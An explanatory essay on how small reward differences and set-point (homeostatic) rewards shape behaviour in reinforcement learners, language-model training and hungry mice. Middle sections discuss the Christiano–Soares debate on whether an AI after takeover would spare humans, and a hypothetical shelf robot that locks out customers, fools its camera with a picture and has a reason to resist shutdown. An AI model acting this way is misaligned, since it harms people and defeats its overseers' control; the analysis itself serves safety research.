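"Increasing the Action Gap" argues that wider gaps between the values of actions matter most when an agent makes many decisions in quick succession. In one test, an agent steered a simulated bicycle every hundredth of a second towards a goal a kilometre away, so each movement contributed little to success. With the calculation changed to widen the gaps, the agent learned to balance and to reach the goal earlier. A related one-line change to a well-known game-playing program also improved its results significantly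 on 60 Atari video games. Both programs got better at acting on small differences without any signal that tracked what was missing.

### How training can magnify a small difference

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually learn from rewards without estimating action values. Training changes how likely they are to write one answer rather than another. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage:

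advantage = (score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four answers score 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1. Scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, give the same advantages. (In practice, programmers often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the match is slightly inexact.) If the two better answers share a feature, such as a politer closing line, training favours it as strongly as it would favour a right answer over a wrong one. Over many rounds, a slight preference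 in the scoring can become a firm habit in the model. Training also magnifies the difference of 0.01 if it was only noise.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected that, for maths questions marked right or wrong, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to those that are very easy or very hard for the model. If seven of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so dividing by it roughly triples the advantages. If four are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages only double.

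Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out the division. It also drops an adjustment for length that gave long wrong answers a smaller penalty per word than short ones. With Dr. GRPO, the scores of 0.50 and 0.51 give advantages of −0.005 and 0.005, a hundred times smaller than those from scores of 0 and 1. A mild preference in the scoring then has only a mild effect on each round of training, although Liu and colleagues did not design the correction for that purpose.

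Later work has mostly supported the diagnosis. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make training unstable. It also shows that Dr. GRPO is the same, apart from a constant factor, as an older method called RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that with large groups and right-or-wrong scores, the division in effect trains the model to increase 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the chance of a right answer. This function rises fastest when p is near 0 or 1.

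*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, presents Dr. GRPO and RLOO as repairs to GRPO, along with a variant called DAPO. DAPO's sampling step discards groups in which every answer gets the same score, because the model can't learn from them, but it would keep a group with scores of 0.50 and 0.51. Companies rarely publish such details about their largest models, so it's unclear how often training still magnifies small differences in this way.

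The effect also makes it hard to infer rewards from behaviour. A softmax robot that goes east on 52.5% of its trips and a language model that nearly always closes politely may both have learned from a reward difference of 0.01. Whether a trained model goes on to pursue reward at all is a separate question.

### The price of a mild preference

An exact reward maximiser acts on a mild preference whenever doing so loses less reward than the gap in value between the two options. This loss includes any reward it could have earned with the same time and energy. Suppose going east is worth 0.01 more to the robot than going west. If the east route carries a penalty of 0.004, going east is still worth 0.006 more, so the robot goes east. If the penalty is 0.02, it goes west. Waiting does not raise the loss it will accept, whereas it would for an agent with a multiplier that grew the longer a preference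 was neglected, so a reward maximiser may never act on some of its preferences.

In 2023, the AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares debated a case in which acting on a weak preference would require giving up very little. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) explains why a powerful AI that was completely indifferent to humanity would destroy it. Christiano replied that the AI might care about humans very slightly, and that this could be enough for it to spare them. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, not 99%.

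He guessed that an AI that could expand into space would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. He argued that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would therefore outweigh the resources at stake. For comparison, he put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and thought that people would willingly spend far more than that on many things, including the decent treatment of fictional characters.

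Suppose that everything else an AI could achieve is worth 1 to it, and that sparing humans would reduce that value by a billionth. The AI spares them if their survival is worth a hundred-millionth to it, because that is more than it loses, but not if their survival is worth only a ten-billionth.

Christiano also gave reasons to expect AI systems to be slightly kind. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and they care a little about the wishes of weaker creatures. Preferences tend to be messy, so a mind with many of them is more likely to include some kindness. Developers train AI systems to imitate people and to treat them well, and a trace of kindness is such a small handicap that training would hardly select against it. He accepted that a system might lose its kindness if it was trained for long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

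Soares replied that his post was about a fully indifferent AI, and that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, those people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that a slight concern would be for the right thing. He argued that there are many ways to "care about the preferences of weak agents" and that most of them don't leave existing humans alive and well. The AI might prefer an improved imitation of humanity, or it might grant people's wishes in ways that ruined them.

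He added that an agent will not devote even a trillionth of its resources to something if a slightly better use is available. Suppose that keeping existing humans is worth 5 to an AI, that replacing them with redesigned ones is worth 6, and that either option uses resources worth 1. The AI values existing humans easily enough to justify keeping them, but it replaces them anyway. Making its concern ten times stronger would not change this, since the values would then be 50 and 60.

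Christiano thought this made kindness seem more fragile than it is. When ordinary people try to help a creature and it hates the help, they try something else, and they don't need a complete theory of its wishes to avoid killing it. During the discussion, Soares moved a little towards Christiano's view and gave more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep humans and warp them instead of killing them. But on the website for their later book, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky still reject the hopeful conclusion, answering "Not in the way that matters" at the start of *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*

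The two disagree mostly about what an AI would care about, not about whether a very weak preference can produce action. Neither had much evidence on the first question, and Christiano's main example is a single species. Neither suggests that the AI would have to miss humans, or feel anything about their absence, before it would spare them.

An AI could satisfy unwelcome weak preferences just as easily. Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness should not also have a trillionth part of cruelty, and Christiano agreed that it might well care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. His estimate of 50% also includes deaths from wars between AI systems and from the takeover itself. In those cases, killing people could bring a much larger advantage, and a slight concern for them would be too weak to prevent it.

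The LessWrong discussion *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"* disputes the inference that an agent with a slight concern for something will give it a slight share of its resources. A maximiser that gives human welfare a weight of one trillionth spends resources on humans only where doing so adds more to its weighted total than any other use would. That could mean spending nothing on them, or much more than a trillionth of its resources.

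The strength of an AI's concern for people can also affect what it does for them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people physically alive would take less than that, and keeping them only as computer copies would take even less. An AI that cared enough to give up the resources for a shelter, but not the larger amount needed to spare the oceans, might boil the oceans and keep people alive in the shelter.

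## Reward defined as distance from a set point

A reward maximiser can act on a small difference in value when nothing is missing. But a designer can also build a deficit into the reward itself, so that the agent is rewarded only for moving closer to a set point. The idea goes back to Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory of 1943. According to Hull, a bodily need such as a shortage of food produces a drive, the drive makes the animal active, and any behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely. In Hull's view, eating is rewarding because it relieves hunger. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it had trouble explaining why animals eat and drink before they run short of anything, or why food delivered straight into a vein doesn't reward them even though it meets the need.

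In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, Keramati and Gutkin adapted Hull's idea for reinforcement learning. Earlier models of bodily regulation worked like a thermostat, triggering a correction whenever the body left its set point. They didn't explain how an animal learns the long series of actions that leads to food. Reinforcement learning explains that, but takes the reward as given. Their theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, combines the two by calculating the reward from the state of the body.

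### Three meals

The theory represents the body as a list of levels, such as energy, water and temperature, each with a set point. Drive is the overall distance from those set points, and the reward for an outcome is the drop in drive it causes.

Suppose an animal has an energy level of 4 and a set point of 10, and each meal adds 3. The drive is the square of the gap between the energy level and the set point, and the reward is the fall in drive. The drive starts at 6² = 36. The first meal brings the level to 7 and the drive to 9, so the reward is 27. The second brings the level to 10 and the drive to 0, for a reward of 9. A third would take the level to 13 and the drive back up to 9, for a reward of −9. The reward for the same meal therefore depends on the animal's energy level when it eats.

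With several needs, the result depends on how the gaps combine. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) gives a general formula that raises each gap to a power, adds them, and takes a root of the sum as the drive. If the drive is straight-line distance, an animal that is 3 short of energy and has no other need has a drive of 3, so a meal that closes the gap gives a reward of 3. If the animal is also 4 short of water, its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The same meal lowers the drive only from 5 to 4, giving a reward of 1. A large need therefore weakens the preference for anything that doesn't relieve it. This fits experiments in which hunger reduced sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus. The effect disappears if the drive is the sum of the squared gaps, because each need then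 contributes separately.

### What the agent maximises

It would be natural to assume that this agent pays a penalty for every step it stays hungry, but it doesn't. If it stands still at level 4, its drive is 36 before the step and 36 after, so its reward is 0. It nevertheless has a reason to eat, which a little algebra brings out. Let D be the drive before a step, D′ the drive after it and γ the discount factor. Then

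reward = D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The bracket D − γD′ is a potential-based shaping bonus, with the potential of each state set to minus its drive. In a task that never ends, and as long as the drive stays within bounds, these brackets add up to the starting drive whatever the agent does:

(D₀ − γD₁) + γ(D₁ − γD₂) + γ²(D₂ − γD₃) + … = D₀

The total discounted reward is therefore

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

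The agent can't change D₀, so it maximises reward by keeping the discounted sum of its future drives as small as possible. The 2014 paper proves this for paths that end at the set point. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) credit a 2024 paper by Yoshida and others with relating the homeostatic reward to shaping.

Here is how it works out for the hungry animal with a discount factor of 0.9, assuming that its energy level changes only when it eats:

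| From level 4, the animal | Rewards | Starting drive | Lasting cost of being off the set point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eats twice at once | 27, 9, 0, 0, … | 36 | 0.90 | 35.10 |
| waits a step, then eats twice | 0, 27, 9, 0, … | 36 | 4.41 | 31.59 |
| never eats | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 36 | 36.00 | 0 |

The difference between the three policies comes entirely from the lasting penalty. If a designer penalised the animal by (1 − γ) times its drive after every step (3.6 per step at level 4) instead of rewarding relief, every total would fall by 36 and eating twice at once would still be best. An animal rewarded for relief and one penalised for need therefore behave identically, so we cannot infer from the sign of the reward whether the animal is suffering.

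The shaping part may still affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a shaping bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Rewarding relief therefore has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with higher value estimates for states closer to the set point.

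The lasting penalty disappears if the discount factor is 1. The whole reward is then a shaping bonus, and the total is the starting drive minus the final drive. An animal that eats now gets the same total reward as one that starves for a thousand steps and then eats. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to walking between two points on a hillside, where the net change in height is the same whatever the route. They conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, and offer this as an explanation for discounting.

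The conclusion depends on defining reward as a drop in drive. If the animal instead received a penalty equal to its drive after every step, the penalties over a thousand steps of starvation would total 36,000 even without discounting. The proof establishes that discounting is necessary for an animal rewarded for reductions in drive. The bonus in the homeostatic reward also isn't quite a shaping bonus when γ is below 1. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that additions of any other form can change which policy is best, unless one makes further assumptions about the task. Here, the difference from a shaping bonus gives the animal a reason to eat soon.

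### A reward maximiser with a gauge

The same agent is an ordinary reward maximiser whose state includes its energy level. An observer who ignored that level would see the agent accept food at noon and refuse it at one o'clock. Keramati and Gutkin remove this inconsistency by treating each combination of surroundings and bodily levels as a separate state, so eating always earns 9 at level 7 and −9 at level 10. Standard learning methods can then find the best policy in theory, but in practice the number of combinations soon becomes too large without some simplification. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* likewise treats processes inside the body as part of the agent's environment.

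Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, are uneasy about treating internal states as part of the environment. They accept that one might treat hunger as a fact about the world, like the presence of an apple. But a hamburger is also worth less to a committed vegetarian, or to someone nervous about an exam, and it's harder to regard a moral attitude or a mood as a property of the external environment. Their objection to the word "external" is fair, but the calculation only requires the state to include everything that affects the reward, whether inside or outside the body.

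The agent needs information about its current level. If it cannot tell level 7 from level 10, it must do the same thing at both, and will either miss a meal worth 9 or eat one worth −9. The warehouse robot could get this information from a gauge on its battery or a display on the wall, or by working out how long it has been since its last charge. If its policy uses an internal gauge to decide when to charge, the gauge's reading meets the definition of a standing deficit signal. The reading helps the robot predict how much reward charging will bring, just as a map helps it predict how long a trip will take, but it doesn't supply a second kind of motive alongside reward.

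Even an agent with a set point doesn't need a deficit at the moment it acts. Keramati and Gutkin discuss a 1980 experiment in which rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. On the first day their temperature fell significantly. Over eight days the fall gradually disappeared, because the rats learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal.

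In their simulation of this, an agent sees the cue and chooses between a warming response and doing nothing. An hour later its temperature drops, whichever it chose. The agent gradually learns to warm itself, because the warming and the drop partly cancel and it stays closer to the set point overall. Its temperature is exactly at the set point when it makes the choice. It acts because it expects a deficit, which enters the calculation like any other expected reward or penalty. This prediction is enough to make it act without the present uneasiness that Locke would have looked for.

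### Multiplying a deficit and adding one

Many simpler models of motivation multiply the size of the deficit by the strength of the incentive, so food attracts an animal in proportion to both how hungry it is and how good the food looks. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, a meal of size K taken at a deficit of g gives a reward of g² − (g − K)², which is 2gK − K². The 2gK term is a multiplicative model, and the −K² term is a correction that lowers the value of a large meal. Keramati and Gutkin show more generally that multiplying deficit by outcome is a linear approximation to the drop in drive.

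The two formulas disagree most when the animal is full. An additive model gives a different answer again. To represent very tasty food, the 2014 paper adds a fixed bonus to the drop in drive. With a bonus of 12, the three meals come out like this:

| Level before the meal | Deficit | Drop in drive | 2 × deficit × meal | Drop in drive plus 12 for taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 27 | 36 | 39 |
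| 7 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 21 |
| 10 | 0 | −9 | 0 | 3 |

If the appeal of food is multiplied by the deficit, an animal with no deficit has no interest in food, however good it looks, but if a bonus for taste is added instead, the animal will still eat for the taste. The bonus has the same effect as raising the set point from 10 to 12. In simulations, agents with tasty food settled above their original set point and ate more in total, which Keramati and Gutkin offer as a possible account of binge eating.

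Multiplying the deficit by the incentive keeps a starving animal from trying to eat where there is no food, because the product is zero when the incentive is zero. If the two were added instead, the animal could go to an empty bowl. But the product is also zero when the deficit is zero, however large the incentive. Keramati and Gutkin raise this objection to *incentive salience theory*, whose mathematical version multiplies the learned value of a cue by a factor for the animal's present bodily state. When the cue for alcohol appears, the rat's temperature is normal, so on their reading the rat would have no motive to warm itself.

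Keramati and Gutkin's theory of habits has a similar difficulty. They suggest that when an animal's bodily state changes, its habit system multiplies the value of every habitual action by the ratio of the new drive to the old one. If the drive doubles, every habit becomes twice as attractive, whether or not it relates to the need. They present this as a rough shortcut for a system that doesn't know what each action leads to, and it is exact only if all the deficits grow or shrink in the same proportion. But when the drive is zero, every value becomes zero. Habit would then give the animal no reason to prefer one action to another, which is close to the old picture of a satisfied animal falling asleep.

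If a single motivational factor multiplies the values of both the robot's routes, an exact maximiser with a mild preference for east still goes east unless the factor is exactly zero. A softmax robot's choices become more random as the factor shrinks, so it follows that preference less reliably. If the factor applies to food but not to routes, hunger affects the robot's preference for east over west only through the time that eating takes.

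In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) tested a design for drones and mobile robots by having simulated agents search for a hidden target in an area with obstacles and no satellite positioning. As an agent's battery or remaining mission time moves away from the desired range, a "motivational gate" adds a growing penalty to its rewards, which steers it towards routes that use fewer resources. Shan and colleagues chose to add a penalty with an upper limit, rather than use multiplication, so that the prediction errors, and therefore the learning, would stay stable.

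An agent with a full battery and plenty of time still looks for the target, because the gate affects only how it searches. In simulations, the complete system learned faster and navigated more safely than standard reinforcement learners. Shan and colleagues attribute both gains to another component, which learns to approach or avoid places based on radio signals, so the gains are not good evidence that the battery signal helped.

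### Agents that regulate themselves and each other

Researchers have combined homeostatic rewards with large neural networks. According to a review by Yoshida and colleagues, such agents have learned from camera images and controlled continuous movements of simulated bodies, and one group has run them on a physical robot. In some simulations, agents learned to walk without any reward for walking, because they had to move to get food. Agents can also learn to move further from a set point temporarily. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which the body shifts its temperature away from normal for a time to help fight an infection. An agent that minimises total deviation over time will accept a temporary increase if it lowers the total, whereas one that always reduces its largest present deficit won't.

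The review also describes work by Dulberg and colleagues in which separate sub-agents each learn to satisfy one need and then compete to choose the next action. This made learning more efficient in complex environments. These results show that set points can motivate rich behaviour, but not that the behaviour requires them. The review is also sympathetic to the theory, since Gutkin helped to create it.

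*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), a study of helping, comes closer to separating information from motivation. It was inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the simplest version of the simulation, one agent, the possessor, has food and the other, the partner, does not. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at every step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The possessor can either eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores its partner's. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

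Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor:

| Can it observe the partner's energy? | Does the partner's drive count in its own? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | It rarely passed food |
| Yes | No | It rarely passed food |
| No | Yes, at half weight | It passed food often, including when the partner didn't need it |
| Yes | Yes, at half weight | It passed food mainly when the partner was low |

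Only the last two kept both agents going for long periods. In two more complicated environments, where the agents had to move to fetch and deliver food, helping again appeared only when the drives were linked.

Knowing that the partner was hungry made no difference to a possessor that got no reward for feeding it. A possessor that always eats keeps its own energy high and then earns no further reward, so it loses nothing when its partner's decline ends the episode. When the two agents' drives are linked, restoring the partner reduces the possessor's drive by about 1.5, compared with about 2.9 for restoring itself. The possessor therefore has a reason to help, and it can see when help is needed by observing the partner.

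This is what one would expect if a deficit signal is useful as information and the reward determines what the agent uses it for. The experiment doesn't show whether the link has to go through a drive. None of the four possessors received a simple reward for each step on which its partner's energy was high, and there's no obvious reason why such a reward wouldn't have taught them to share.

### Do human values come from set points?

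Juechems and Summerfield think that set points could explain much more than hunger. They start from what they call the reward paradox. A researcher who trains a program on a video game gives it points, but an animal in nature receives no such signal. It perceives the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace and has to work out for itself what these are worth. If it has a desired state and can estimate its distance from that state, getting closer can serve as the reward.

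Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people acquire new set points as they learn, for things like financial security, professional status or moral worth. A school student who had to compare every possible career by its total future reward would face an impossible calculation. They propose that she instead decides to become a lawyer and then does whatever brings her closer to that goal, such as studying for law school entrance exams. This might make the later choices much easier. But distance from a set point can't settle her initial choice of law over medicine, because she doesn't have the set point until she has made that choice.

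Some of Juechems and Summerfield's evidence is easier to explain without set points than they allow. In one experiment, participants ran a virtual zoo and earned an amount equal to the number of lions or the number of elephants, whichever was smaller. People with 2 lions and 6 elephants tended to choose lions, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance. But a third lion would have earned them 1 more and a seventh elephant nothing, so a plain reward maximiser would also choose the lion. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that the experiment is limited because both animals ultimately stood for money.

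The behaviour of taxi drivers is harder for a reward maximiser to imitate. On shifts of variable length, drivers tended to go home once they had earned a fixed amount, even when customers were plentiful and fares were high. Someone trying to earn as much as possible for their effort would work longer on good days and go home early on bad ones. A daily earnings target explains the drivers' behaviour well, although a driver might also have a target because it's a simple rule for deciding when to stop.

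Juechems and Summerfield don't claim that all value comes from set points. They accept that liking alone drives some of what people do, such as buying shoes on impulse or eating more dessert when they are full. Keramati and Gutkin likewise limit their theory to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and leave social rewards and novelty for later work. The robot's preference for the east route would also be hard to explain with a set point, because the robot isn't trying to maintain any quantity of eastward travel. The reward paradox doesn't arise for the robot, because its designers chose its rewards.

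### Set points as a limit on what an AI pursues

Set points are appealing for AI safety. A robot that gets a reward of 1 for every box it puts on a shelf always gains by adding another. If its goal is instead to keep exactly 100 boxes there, a 101st box lowers its reward, so it has no use for a second warehouse full of boxes.

Some evidence suggests that homeostatic learners also avoid extremes while still learning. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could raise or lower its internal level by one unit at a time, starting at 30 with a set point of 0. In a million trials, it never went further than 40 from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. An agent that moved outwards soon learned that each step was punished, and turned back before reaching dangerous levels. The pattern persisted without discounting. However, this way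 of avoiding extremes depends on being able to change course after a small step, so it gives no protection where a single action can do irreversible harm.

A more serious problem is that an agent can satisfy a limited goal and still go to unlimited lengths to make sure of it. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the robot will find the shelf 10 boxes short. The squared gap is 100, so the expected drive is 0.1. Over a task that never ends, a constant expected drive of 0.1 carries a lasting penalty of exactly 0.1. A guard on the door that cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000 is worth 0.09 to the robot. A second precaution that cuts it to 1 in 100,000 is worth 0.009, and a third that cuts it tenfold again is worth 0.0009. The benefits shrink quickly but never reach zero, and an exact maximiser takes any precaution whose benefit exceeds its drawbacks.

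A penalty for each precaution limits how many the robot takes. If each one subtracts 0.01 from its reward, the robot hires the guard and takes no further precautions. A range of acceptable levels, say from 95 to 105 boxes, would keep it from responding to small shortages, but it would still have a reason to reduce the chance of the stock falling outside the range.

The robot may also treat the people it works for as a disturbance. When a customer takes a box, the gap becomes 1 and the robot gets −1. If it replaces the box on the next step, it gets 1, which is worth 0.9 at a discount factor of 0.9, so each sale lowers its discounted return by 0.1. The robot would lock the shelf if doing so carried no penalty. A shopkeeper keeps 100 boxes on the shelf so that customers can buy them, but the set point doesn't include that purpose.

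The robot's reward also depends on measuring the level correctly. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that animals use taste and smell to estimate how much a food will reduce their needs. This would explain why animals work for saccharin, a sweetener without calories. A robot that counts boxes with a camera could similarly misjudge the level, or it could learn to put a picture of a full shelf in front of the lens.

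Whether the shelf robot has a reason to avoid shutdown depends on whether missing boxes still count after it shuts down. At the set point the starting drive is 0, so the formula gives a total reward of at most 0. If shutdown ends the rewards, a robot with a full shelf loses nothing and may gain, because it avoids the penalties from future sales. The delivery robot, by contrast, would lose all the reward it expected from its deliveries. But if the designers want the shelf to stay full whether or not the robot is running, and keep counting missing boxes after shutdown, every box that nobody replaces adds to the lasting penalty, which gives the robot a reason to keep itself switched on.

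## What hunger, pleasure and apathy show about acting without a deficit

Neuroscientists can learn more about hunger by switching the neurons involved on and off than by watching a hungry animal eat, which can't show whether relief from hunger rewards the animal or hunger itself punishes it. Most of this work concerns *AgRP neurons*, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. These neurons become more active as a mouse goes without food, and activating them makes a mouse that has just eaten eat voraciously.

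### Is hunger something to escape?

In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), Betley, Xu and colleagues tested whether mice dislike the activity of AgRP neurons. They altered the neurons so that light from an implanted fibre made them fire. Well-fed mice then ate one flavour of calorie-free gel with the light on and another with it off, and afterwards they liked the first flavour less than before. Mice also learned to avoid the side of a chamber where entering switched the light on. Silencing the neurons had the opposite effect in mice that were short of food, which came to prefer the side where the neurons had been quiet. Well-fed mice showed no such preference, presumably because they had little hunger to reduce.

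The best evidence that animals act to reduce the signal came from an experiment in which mice had to press a lever more and more times for each pellet. Eleven mice were short of food, and another 11 were well fed but had their AgRP neurons kept active by light for the whole session, even after the levers were gone. Both groups pressed about equally at first. Over 15 sessions, the hungry mice kept pressing, while the stimulated mice slowed almost to the rate of fed mice that received no light. Betley and colleagues propose that food had lost part of its value to the stimulated mice because eating could no longer quieten the neurons.

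If mice eat mainly to switch off an unpleasant signal, they should also press a lever that switches it off directly. Betley and colleagues tried to train mice to do this and failed, and they couldn't get food-restricted mice to work to silence the neurons that produce the signal. The stimulated mice that had stopped working for pellets still ate as much free food as before. So hunger seems mildly unpleasant to mice and affects which places and flavours they prefer, but the unpleasantness doesn't explain why a hungry mouse works so hard for food.

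### Eating after the neurons fall silent

In recordings from awake mice, AgRP neurons go quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite. If their firing makes the mouse eat, it's odd that the mouse doesn't lose interest as soon as food appears.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, tested whether earlier activity in these neurons was enough to make mice eat. They stimulated the neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food in the cage, switched off the laser and then offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after an overnight fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount they ate in the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and delaying the food by half an hour made only a modest difference. After an hour of stimulation, the mice also pressed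 a food lever 223 times on average, compared with 28 times for a lever that did nothing.

Three years later, Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019), in *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, found that mice need neuropeptide Y (NPY) to keep eating after the laser goes off. NPY is one of three chemicals released by AgRP neurons that can affect feeding. When the laser alternated between two minutes on and two minutes off, ordinary mice ate equally in both periods, but mice without NPY stopped eating within seconds of the laser going off. Restoring NPY in the AgRP neurons alone brought back the lasting hunger, which took about 4 minutes to build up and about 47 minutes to fade.

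Laser stimulation only roughly imitates natural activity, because the neurons do not naturally all fire together. Mice born without NPY eat fairly normally in everyday life, so something else must be able to replace it.

Hunger in mice does involve a standing signal, but the firing of AgRP neurons is only part of it. The firing drops when the mouse expects food, and the lasting effect of NPY keeps the mouse eating. *Metabolic sensing in AgRP neurons integrates homeostatic state with dopamine signalling* (Reichenbach, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) reports that the firing stays low only if calories follow.

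Thirst works differently. When Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons for an hour before giving mice water, the stimulation did not change how much they drank afterwards. When they stimulated the neurons while water was available, the mice licked the spout 508 times on average, compared with 3 times without stimulation. So mice have one need signal that must be active while they act and another that can drive action after it has stopped.

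### Relief or extra reward

Chen and colleagues argued that hunger works mainly by making food more rewarding. They stimulated fed mice with a laser for half an hour, switched it off, and then gave them whichever of two gels they liked less. After four days, the mice preferred that gel. Betley and colleagues had found the reverse, but they had kept the stimulation on while the mice ate.

Relief could explain both results. If stimulation is unpleasant, a mouse may come to dislike a flavour it tastes during stimulation and like one it tastes just as stimulation stops.

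Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain by relief. With food in the cage, well-fed mice learned to press a lever that turned on their AgRP neurons for five seconds, and they typically ate after a round of pressing. Once trained, they kept pressing even in sessions without food. Mice trained with no food in the cage hardly pressed. The mice evidently sought hunger because there was something to eat, not because it was pleasant in itself, much as people go for a walk to work up an appetite. An agent rewarded only for reducing its drive would have no reason to press the lever, because it would lose more by raising its drive than it could gain by lowering it again later.

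Recent experiments measuring dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps animals learn about and pursue rewards, support the idea that hunger adds to the reward from food. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* reports that activity in AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, amplifies the dopamine response to food through the neuropeptide NPY. This activity doesn't raise dopamine by itself, or amplify the response to a drug or a non-food object. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, activating AgRP neurons in five fed mice raised their success rate on food trials from 21.9% to 64.8%.

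These findings don't rule out relief from hunger as a motive, since food could become more attractive while hunger was also unpleasant. Chen and colleagues accept that an unpleasant signal may help drive the search for food before any is in sight. But the fed mice in the last experiment still earned food on about a fifth of the trials without any added hunger. The hunger signal greatly increased a motive they already had.

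### Mice without hunger neurons

Luquet, Perez and colleagues (2005), in *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice*, tested whether mice need the neurons by killing them with a toxin that affects only cells with a particular added receptor. Mice that lost about 85% of the neurons as newborns grew up around 11% lighter than others but ate just as much, even after a 12-hour fast. Mice that lost the neurons as adults were eating less than a fifth of the normal amount within a week, and starved.

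The adults could still drink, and hand-feeding kept them alive. *Regulation of substrate utilization and adiposity by Agrp neurons* later reported that mice given liquid food through a stomach tube survived the loss and gained weight. So the adults could still use food but had stopped seeking it.

Luquet and colleagues suggest that a newborn's brain can reorganise to compensate. If so, the newborns show that mice can feed without these cells, but not that they can feed without any deficit signal. The compensation is also incomplete. Such mice eat normally when food is always available, but *The p75 neurotrophin receptor in AgRP neurons is necessary for homeostatic feeding* notes that they fail to eat more when food is available only in the daytime, when mice normally eat little. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* reports that they were worse at finding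 food in a maze, although they performed normally on some other learning tests.

The adult result is now disputed. In *Ablation of neurons expressing agouti-related protein, but not melanin concentrating hormone* (2012), obese mice that lacked the hormone leptin stopped eating for two weeks after losing the neurons, then gradually recovered. In 2023, a group killed the neurons in adult mice by two different methods and found no fall in everyday eating or body weight. The mice did eat differently after a fast, and one of the researchers told Medical Xpress (2023) that the neurons may matter more when food is scarce.

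It isn't clear why the earlier mice starved when these did not. Luquet and colleagues had warned that suddenly losing the neurons in adulthood might disrupt other pathways the animal needs. If the newer result holds up, AgRP neurons are less like a switch that makes eating possible and more like a system for coping with shortage. Such a system would help animals survive, but it would not be a general requirement for acting.

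### Pursuit that repairs nothing

Before training their mice, Chen and colleagues let them choose between strawberry and orange gel. The mice ate more of one flavour than the other, even though they had free access to food, the gels contained no calories, and nobody was stimulating their neurons. This is about as close as a mouse comes to the warehouse robot's preference for the east route, because neither flavour could reduce an energy deficit.

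In a classic experiment, reported in *Reward Value of a Non-Nutritive Sweet Taste* (1950), Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats would learn the way through a simple maze for a drink of saccharin solution. This was awkward for Hull's theory, since the calorie-free drink couldn't have reduced the rats' need for food. The experiment shows that a reward doesn't have to repair a deficit, but because the rats were hungry, it doesn't show that animals pursue rewards when they have no deficit. Rats with unlimited food also drink saccharin solution, which is better evidence that animals do this.

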